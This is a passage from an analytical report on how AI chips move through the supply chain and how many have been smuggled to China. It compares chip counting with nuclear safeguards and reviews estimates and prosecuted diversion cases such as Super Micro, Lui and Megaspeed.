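Many more companies handle the chip from here on. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build boards and servers, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. The largest cloud companies buy in bulk. Smaller customers often go through distributors and resellers, who may sell to other resellers.

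| Step | Companies involved | What an inspector could count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines | ASML alone, for the most advanced type | Machines delivered and still in place |
| Wafers and dies | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips | Wafers started, dies that pass testing |
| Memory | Three main makers | Stacks shipped |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Finished chips |
| Boards and servers | Many manufacturers and brands | Boards and servers shipped |
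| Distribution and resale | Any number of firms | Invoices and customs entries |
| Data centres | Five large owners and thousands of smaller ones | Installed chips, electricity use |

AI chips have many buyers, but ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An inspector who visited only those five companies would see most of the world's AI chips. Smugglers can still get chips through the other owners, who hold millions of them.

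People who favour chip controls tend to focus on the start of this chain, where a government could learn from TSMC's records how many chips exist and would have only one manufacturer to persuade. Critics tend to focus on the middle, because if a chip disappears between a reseller and its customer, TSMC's records would not show where it went. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by comparing what one plant reports sending with what the next reports receiving. Doing the same for chips would require a report from every reseller.

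Customs records are a poor substitute. Their codes for processors and computers are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to the trade-data site World Trade Atlas. The importing and exporting countries' records don't always match, either. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show which servers moved or who has them.

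### Why packaging is the best place to count

AI chips are easier to count at TSMC's advanced packaging stage than at the wafer stage, because most advanced wafers become parts for phones and PCs. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The same four companies took 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, so an inspector counting packages would be counting mostly AI chips. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were also using nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

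Wafer counts have another weakness, which is that some dies come out defective. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them shrinks exponentially with the area of the die:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

With one defect per 10 cm² on average, 43 per cent of 850 mm² dies would work, compared with 67 per cent of 400 mm² dies. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cut its dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² for its 2026 model. Epoch AI thinks it did so to lose fewer dies to defects.

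A dishonest manufacturer could hide working chips by overstating its defect rate, much as the operator of a plutonium plant could pass off a theft as measurement error. Suppose a factory starts 200,000 wafers in a year, enough for 12 million large dies. If it reports that 50 per cent of the dies work when 55 per cent do, 600,000 good dies go unreported. That is enough for 300,000 Blackwell chips, which use two dies each. An inspector could demand to see the rejects, but would have to test them to confirm that they were faulty.

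But the dies are useless on their own. A Blackwell chip takes eight stacks of memory, so the cheat would need 2.4 million unreported stacks and somewhere to package them. An inspector who compared the records for dies, memory and packages would have a good chance of noticing. No single company could falsify all three unless the memory makers cooperated.

### How many AI chips are there?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026. For Huawei, the estimates are 800,000 and 1.5 million. The difference is much larger in computing power, because the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is equivalent to 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip to only about 0.6. Nvidia's output for 2026 comes to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000.

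Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has them made through the American company Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon and AMD also sell or use large numbers of chips they designed themselves.

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is more than 20 million. So if a registry had opened in January 2026 and recorded only new chips, by December it would have covered more than half of the AI computing power ever sold.

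The short lifespan of AI chips gives inspectors an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, so an undeclared stock from the 1970s still matters. AI chips last roughly three to six years, according to Epoch AI, and newer chips outperform them well before they fail. A registry that recorded only new chips would therefore become fairly complete within a few years.

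All these figures are estimates from outside the companies. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI makes them. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch divides revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. For Amazon, it uses satellite data and company statements to estimate the size of the largest data centres, then works out how many more chips the company probably has elsewhere.

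The results are uncertain. Most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, though Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in the others. For Huawei's 2025 production, You and colleagues found estimates ranging from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). They suspect the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

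The IAEA has better information because states must declare the nuclear material they hold. It reports that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Baker reported that the IAEA spent $150 million on verification in 2022, which would buy about 3,750 of Nvidia's B300 chips at roughly $40,000 each.

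An inspectorate of that size could cover a large part of the world's AI chips. If the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were spread evenly over 1,300 data centres, each site would have about 12,000. That many H100s would draw more than 8 megawatts on their own, so the buildings would be large and fairly conspicuous. The thousands of smaller sites would be much harder to cover.

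### What is a significant quantity of chips?

No treaty sets a number of chips that matters in the way that 8 kg of plutonium does. One candidate is the size of a leading AI cluster. In September 2024 Colossus 1, a data centre built by Elon Musk's AI company, became the largest in the world at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. As a share of Nvidia's output for 2026:

100,000 ÷ 23,000,000 = 0.43%

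Every 38 hours or so, Nvidia sells as much computing power as Colossus 1 has. Someone who diverted one in every 230 chips could assemble a second Colossus 1 within a year, using about 25,600 chips of average 2026 performance.

The answer depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Time Nvidia takes to sell that much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
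| BIS limit on remote access, November 2026 | 758 | 0.003% | 17 minutes |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 0.43% | 38 hours |
| New Carlisle, mid-2026 | 700,000 | 3% | 11 days |

Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic. It runs on Amazon's own chips, so comparing it with Nvidia's output gives only a sense of scale. Epoch AI puts its cost at $35 billion, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it. The size of the largest cluster has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, so a threshold based on it would soon be out of date. A threshold based on the computing power a dangerous model needs would fall as algorithms improved.

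With 100,000 H100-equivalents as the unit, the chip inspector's task looks easier than the nuclear inspector's in one respect. Nvidia's sales ledger should account for every chip, whereas the expected measurement error at a plant like Rokkasho is ten times the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

Anyone without access to the ledger faces far more uncertainty. A factor-of-two range around 23 million would run from about 16 million to 32 million, a difference of 160 clusters. Even if the true range for Nvidia is much narrower, public estimates cannot show whether one cluster's worth of chips has gone missing.

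The world's total stock of chips is also small when counted in clusters the size of Colossus 1. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would make 200 of them. A large power reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium. That is 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities, so a single reactor produces 200 significant quantities in eight years. The sheer volume of chips is therefore a weak argument against counting them, because it takes so many to matter.

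### Moving chips and moving plutonium

Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would fill less than half a litre. A hundred thousand H100s would weigh about 120 tonnes as loose cards (about 1.2 kg each) and more than 1,600 tonnes in complete servers (about 130 kg for every eight chips).

A thief could therefore get one bomb's worth of plutonium in a single theft, but a smuggler would need many successful shipments to assemble a Colossus 1. Suppose the smuggler sends 12,500 servers in 125 batches of 100, and customs officers have a 1 per cent chance of stopping each batch. The chance that every batch gets through is about 28 per cent (0.99^125), so the authorities would probably stop at least one and learn of the smuggling. On average, though, 99 per cent of the servers would still arrive.

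Small shipments of chips are also valuable. An H100 costs upwards of $20,000, so a loose card is worth about $17,000 per kilogram. Reactor fuel costs a few thousand dollars per kilogram, and weapons-grade material has no open market. Twenty cards would weigh 24 kg, about as much as a full suitcase, and cost at least $400,000. Complete servers are less convenient to ship. The eight chips in one are worth at least $160,000, or about $1,200 per kilogram of server, but a server still fits in an ordinary air-freight crate.

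Radiation detectors at ports can also help border officials catch nuclear smugglers, but not chip smugglers. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays that the detectors can pick up through the wall of a container, though radiation from highly enriched uranium is weaker and easier to shield. A chip that is switched off emits no such radiation. An X-ray scanner will show a circuit board, but thousands of legal shipments contain circuit boards, so an officer would have to open the box and know what to look for.

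The physical differences therefore make it easier for inspectors to detect large amounts of chips, but easier for smugglers to move small amounts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, which suggests that small amounts add up to a large number.

### How much does Chinese production change?

Everything so far assumes that the chips come from TSMC. A count taken there would miss chips made in China, and their number is growing quickly.

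The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them (34 per cent), 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), a Russian report of figures that Reuters had seen. Huawei supplied 572,000 (28 per cent), and nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC follows increased their shipments. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also put Chinese makers ahead in their home market by July.

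Other figures differ widely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market was zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese makers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end chip market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huang may have meant only official sales, while IDC may have included chips that arrived through intermediaries. Analysts' estimates for the world's second-largest AI market differ by hundreds of thousands of chips.

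Makers' shares of the number of chips produced also exaggerate how far Chinese makers have caught up, because their chips are weaker. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. According to Epoch AI, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 per cent in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

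Supply chain bottlenecks explain much of this gap. Export controls keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so the country's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to use older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC is expanding anyway and aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month, a fivefold increase in two years.

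Memory is an even tighter constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, half use slower memory of a kind found in ordinary devices, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 510,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. A teardown found that Huawei's leading chip of 2025 also contained processor dies made by TSMC.

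Chinese memory makers are increasing production, but Nvidia is improving at the same time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. By then, however, Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte:

11 × 9 = 99

On those assumptions, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese firms supplied, it would reach about 11 per cent. A government that wanted to limit Chinese production would therefore have good reason to count memory stacks as well as finished chips.

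People draw opposite conclusions from this. The AI Frontiers essay expects Chinese firms to learn to make their own chips and says export controls give them a reason to do so. It argues that controls buy time and do little more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls. McGuire wrote it after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200 to China.

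The production figures for the next few years support McGuire. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. A forecast that far ahead could easily be wrong, but Huawei would have to beat it by a very wide margin to catch up.

McGuire's argument, though, is about keeping a lead. Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which is reassuring if the aim is for American companies to have far more computing power than Chinese ones. But that output is still 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost nine clusters the size of Colossus 1. If the aim is to prevent anyone from assembling even one such cluster unobserved, as the IAEA tries to do with a bomb's worth of plutonium, export controls can no longer achieve it, because China already makes enough chips itself. Software problems and the division of these chips among many buyers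 reduce the real number of clusters, but Huawei's output is still large enough that a worldwide count would have to include it. Inspectors could count those chips only with China's consent, just as the IAEA needs a state's agreement before it can inspect an enrichment plant.

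## How are controlled chips diverted, and how many have been?

In most known cases of AI chip smuggling, a manufacturer sold the chips openly to a company that could lawfully buy them, and someone then sent them on to China. The trade seems to have grown large only after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023. Allen said in written testimony to the US House science committee that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before that month. Industry contacts told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

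### From a legal sale to a Chinese buyer

A typical scheme begins with a buyer in a country where US companies can sell AI chips without a licence. The buyer tells the manufacturer that it will use the servers itself, and supplies false papers to match. Once the servers arrive, a broker ships them on to China (transshipment), often after disguising the cargo. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they label shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* describes a ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company before investigators broke it up in 2025.

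Nvidia often doesn't know who the final customer is. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. A seller can question its own customer, but it has to take that customer's word about the next buyer.

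Suppose that 3 per cent of companies would divert a shipment if they got the chance. The risk of diversion is then 3 per cent for a chip that has one owner after leaving the manufacturer, and nearly 9 per cent (1 − 0.97³) for a chip that has three. The manufacturer also knows least about the later owners. American officers have few chances to inspect shipments, because most of these chips are made outside the United States.

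Once the chips reach China, dealers advertise them openly online, because Chinese law does not forbid their sale. The profits are large. One broker's batch of about 2,000 chips would have cost roughly $50 million at manufacturers' prices and sold for $103 million, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit on three reported deals, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

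### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far involves servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty. The following account comes from prosecutors, mostly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and they have not yet presented it to a jury.

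Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, which servers to order, and false records named Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

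Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. The shipments were rushed because a new rule was due to require US licences for sales to many more countries from that May. "Let us run fast before May 13!" Liaw allegedly wrote in a message that Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect.

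Super Micro's compliance staff did notice Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- In the quarter ending June 2024, Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million. In October the staff paused its shipments and began an audit.
- In April 2025 they paused shipments again, but soon lifted the hold.
- In August 2025 they sent auditors to look at the servers. Days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and that hold was still in place in March 2026.

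The defendants allegedly got past these checks with inside help. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). For the August visit, the conspirators filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers because the real ones were already gone.

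They reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them on the dummies, and packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Nuclear inspectors use radiation detectors to check for dummy fuel assemblies, and a fake is unlikely to pass. The Super Micro dummies could pass only if the inspector read the stickers and never switched a server on. Allen cites a December 2024 report in The Information, eight months before the August audit, that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of Super Micro servers they had already shipped and attaching them to other machines before inspections.

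Prosecutors have not named Company-1. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identify it as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI effort, and say the Chinese technology company Alibaba was one of several final customers. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. US authorities have not publicly accused either company.

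In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty, but according to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese report on Sun's plea, Chang had not yet appeared in court. Super Micro faces no charges. It says an independent investigation found that its current senior managers did not know of the scheme.

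Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. That is more than Colossus 1 had when it was the world's largest AI data centre. It is less clear how many of the chips reached China. The prosecutors say that "most" of the servers went there, but the only amount they specify is the $510 million.

### Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a charge, not yet proved in court, that he smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through third countries.

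Lui was an outside customer, unlike Liaw, who helped run the company that made the servers. Prosecutors say Lui gave American manufacturers false documents about where their products were going, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The servers went to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no licence, and then to China. Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*, citing the indictment, reports that Lui allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies.

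One purchase order covered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. If every server cost that much and held eight chips, $300 million would have bought about 1,070 servers with a total of about 8,500 chips.

The shipments allegedly began in 2023, three years before the arrest, so a count of known cases in early 2026 would not have included Lui's.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips for data centres in the region. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI quotes both GPU counts from press reports.

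136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

The 50,000 unaccounted-for chips didn't necessarily go to China. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalogue. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of them were diverted.

The US Commerce and Justice Departments are criminally investigating whether Megaspeed routed chips to Chinese companies, The Korea Times reported in early December 2026. Singapore is investigating whether the company made false declarations about its purchases and whether servers sent to Malaysia were then shipped elsewhere. Officials from both countries inspected Megaspeed's premises in 2025, and Singapore did not find enough evidence to bring charges.

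Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips never entered his country, although the company routed them through it to others. Presumably he meant that Singapore handled only the paperwork. If he is right, Singaporean customs officers could not have inspected the chips. He added that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want smugglers to use it to get round them.

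Megaspeed's ownership is also hard to establish. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks using public records, traced it from a Chinese gaming company to another Singapore firm, Swiftdata, whose owners remain unclear. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and Nvidia found well over half of the chips where they were supposed to be. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, an article about the C4ADS study, nevertheless treats the whole amount as hardware that went to China.

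### Dies, trade records and an open port

In the largest alleged diversion, front companies are said to have obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. None of them were Nvidia chips. Because the false end user was TSMC's own customer, a perfect count at the factory would have recorded every die but attributed them to the wrong company. CNAS treats these chips as a separate source of Chinese computing power and excludes them from its estimate of smuggled chips.

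C4ADS looked for diversion in trade and procurement records. One route is through Chinese universities and research institutes, which buy a few restricted chips as part of much larger equipment contracts. C4ADS found 56 chips sold this way between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Sellers also ship chips through Vietnam, India or Malaysia, a route that accounted for $13.4 million of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there from Taiwan looks routine. Some of the chips then went on to Hong Kong, where one importer traded $8.7 million worth in one day in March 2025. A third route uses shell companies like those around Megaspeed.

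These sums are tiny compared with the Super Micro case, in which $510 million of servers allegedly went to China in a few weeks. That is 38 times what C4ADS found on its Southeast Asian route in four years. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, so it missed any that smugglers labeled as something else, such as tea. Its figures help identify the routes but are nearly useless for estimating how much moves along them.

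Lava, an Israeli security firm, searched the internet for controlled chips and found 32 of Nvidia's B300s, enough to fill four servers, in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to Tom's Hardware, the servers' operator had been running an Nvidia program that monitors server health, and outsiders can sometimes read its output without a password. The method identifies the chip model with some confidence, but the location with much less. Lava could not say where the chips physically were, and a telecom company's network can extend abroad. The method would also miss any operator who set a password.

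Slightly more is known about how such chips are diverted. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of B300s to China. The scheme allegedly used a Taiwanese server trader on the list of approved buyers.

### Getting from known cases to a total

Every estimate of the total number of diverted chips starts with detected smuggling and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Researchers at CNAS made the first detailed estimate, for 2024. They assumed two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from manufacturers and send part of the stock to China.

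CNAS didn't know how many front companies there were or how much each one bought, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each unknown input a range of plausible values, then had a computer repeatedly pick a value from each range at random and calculate the total. Its estimate ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. That many chips would provide about 10 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year.

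CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and loose-card listings about 400, which implied roughly 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. The total may count some chips twice, since two dealers can advertise the same batch, as happened with the RTX 5090 servers in October 2026.

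In April 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate covering 2024 and 2025. It separately estimated how many chips left the legal supply chain and how many chips dealers sold in China. The two figures should be about the same, because a smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach the Chinese market.

For the supply end, Epoch AI listed twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power, and nobody has been charged over Megaspeed. The calculation then runs roughly like this:

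total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of all diversion that comes to light

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of these ranges, plus the other ten cases, total about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then subtracts about a fifth because some of the reports may be wrong, which leaves about 153,000.

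The last step matters most. Epoch AI's middle guess is that a quarter of diversion comes to light:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

If only a tenth comes to light, the total is 1.5 million. If four-fifths does, it is 191,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can produce almost the entire spread. (Epoch AI puts the top of its range for the rate at 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note.)

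Epoch AI's estimate of the detection rate was guided by studies of other crimes rather than of chip smuggling. In those studies, about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud comes to light. Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is more like fraud than drug smuggling, because catching one regular smuggler can expose years of past shipments. That seems reasonable and fits the Super Micro indictment well, but nobody has checked it. Lui's case is a small piece of evidence that the list was incomplete, since his 8,500 or so chips would add about 5 per cent to its total, unless he supplied one of the anonymous brokers already on it.

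To estimate how many smuggled chips are sold in China, Epoch AI follows CNAS in multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI therefore assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers that year, and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters gave fewer counts. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Some dealers told journalists they had dozens of chips, and one described a single order for 2,000, so Epoch AI uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each dealer.

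The estimate is very uncertain because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of dealers and the number of chips each sells in a year. Sales could range from about 7,800 chips, if 38 dealers sold 204 each, to 1.8 million, if 150 sold 12,000 each. Totals near these extremes are less likely, because some dealers' good years partly offset others' bad ones. Epoch AI varies each dealer's sales separately but also moves them all up or down together, as a change in the law might. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips. Finally, it adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The resulting estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

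Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the supply side because indictments contain actual quantities. Its final estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The blended range is much narrower than either original range. Averaging narrows the range when two estimates err independently, because one is often too high when the other is too low. These two are only partly independent, since several brokers appear in both sets of evidence and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the total exceeds 300,000, although its own model gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

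### Chips or computing power?

Epoch AI compares its results with the CNAS figure for 2024 and a 2025 projection by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the China newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges.

| | CNAS for 2024, Zakaria for 2025 | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
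| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Tavenner writes that by one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, but doesn't say whose estimate it is. Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips would match. Zakaria's figure of 452,000 would too, except that it is in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips. Confusing the two units can make one estimate look like two.

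Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but that their computing power tripled, because half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. The Blackwells are also the main reason Epoch AI's total is so much higher than that of Zakaria, who assumed more H100s.

The rough agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it would be if they were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its dealer model from CNAS, so all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024.

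Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI says the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 100,000 chips. That would put about a fifth of Epoch AI's total through Malaysia alone, which is at least the right order of magnitude but doesn't help much in determining whether the total is closer to 200,000 chips or a million.

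### Nvidia's half of one per cent

Nvidia says the scale of diversion is exaggerated. When Lava published its finding, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that governments, researchers and the media had found only insignificant diversion, "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson called smuggling a "nonfactor" and said tens of millions of GPUs were in service in approved countries.

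Nvidia didn't say what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of those 20 million GPUs, half of one per cent is 100,000, which is more than the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro servers. So Nvidia's figure could be accurate even if everything in that indictment is too.

The total from court cases leaves out Megaspeed's missing chips and any diversion that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's central estimate, which tries to include both, is that diverted chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That is a small fraction, but Nvidia sells so many chips that half of one per cent of its 2026 output would be enough for another Colossus 1.

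Nvidia's choice of denominator obscures how much smuggling has added to China's computing power. The spokesperson also called the diverted chips a drop in the bucket next to China's own computing power, but the cases on Epoch AI's list alone, if all are true, equal about a quarter of what China made itself or bought legally. On the central estimate, smuggling supplied about a third of all the computing power in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would put the smuggled share closer to a quarter.

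Nvidia makes a better argument when it points out that its critics' totals depend on a guess about undetected smuggling. But that guess would have to be far too high for the true share to be a nonfactor rather than a quarter or a third.

After Lui's arrest, Nvidia also called smuggling "a losing proposition" legally, economically and technically. But Epoch AI estimates that chips resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge, so buyers and sellers there seem to find the trade worthwhile.

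### Why chips have no balance sheet

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled are extrapolated from the smugglers who were caught, whereas a nuclear plant calculates its "material unaccounted for" by measuring the material it has. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from about three to sixteen clusters the size of Colossus 1. Better measuring instruments would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about how many smugglers there are.

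Only the Megaspeed figures resemble nuclear accounting. Assuming that no chips had legitimately left, subtracting the chips Nvidia found from the chips Megaspeed imported is the same calculation that a nuclear plant operator does every year. An operator missing 50,000 items would have to explain the gap immediately. No regulator had asked Megaspeed for an annual balance, and its gap was discovered because journalists compared a catalogue Nvidia had made with import records.

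If every owner had to report what it received, sold and still held, governments could do this subtraction for all of them. Lui's alleged scheme would have been harder to run, because his customers in Malaysia would have had to account for their servers each year. The Super Micro scheme might still have worked, because Company-1 could have reported that every server was in its warehouse. Its records would have added up until an inspector found that the machines with the reported serial numbers were fakes.

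## Can a single chip be identified and traced from owner to owner?

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could pass for real ones because anyone can peel off a serial-number label and stick it on another machine. AI chips also have identifiers that are much harder to copy:

| Identifier | Who can check it | Must the chip be on? | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial number on a label | Anyone who can see the label | No | Someone moves or copies the label |
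| Number stored in the hardware | Anyone who can use the server's software | Yes | The owner alters the software to report another number |
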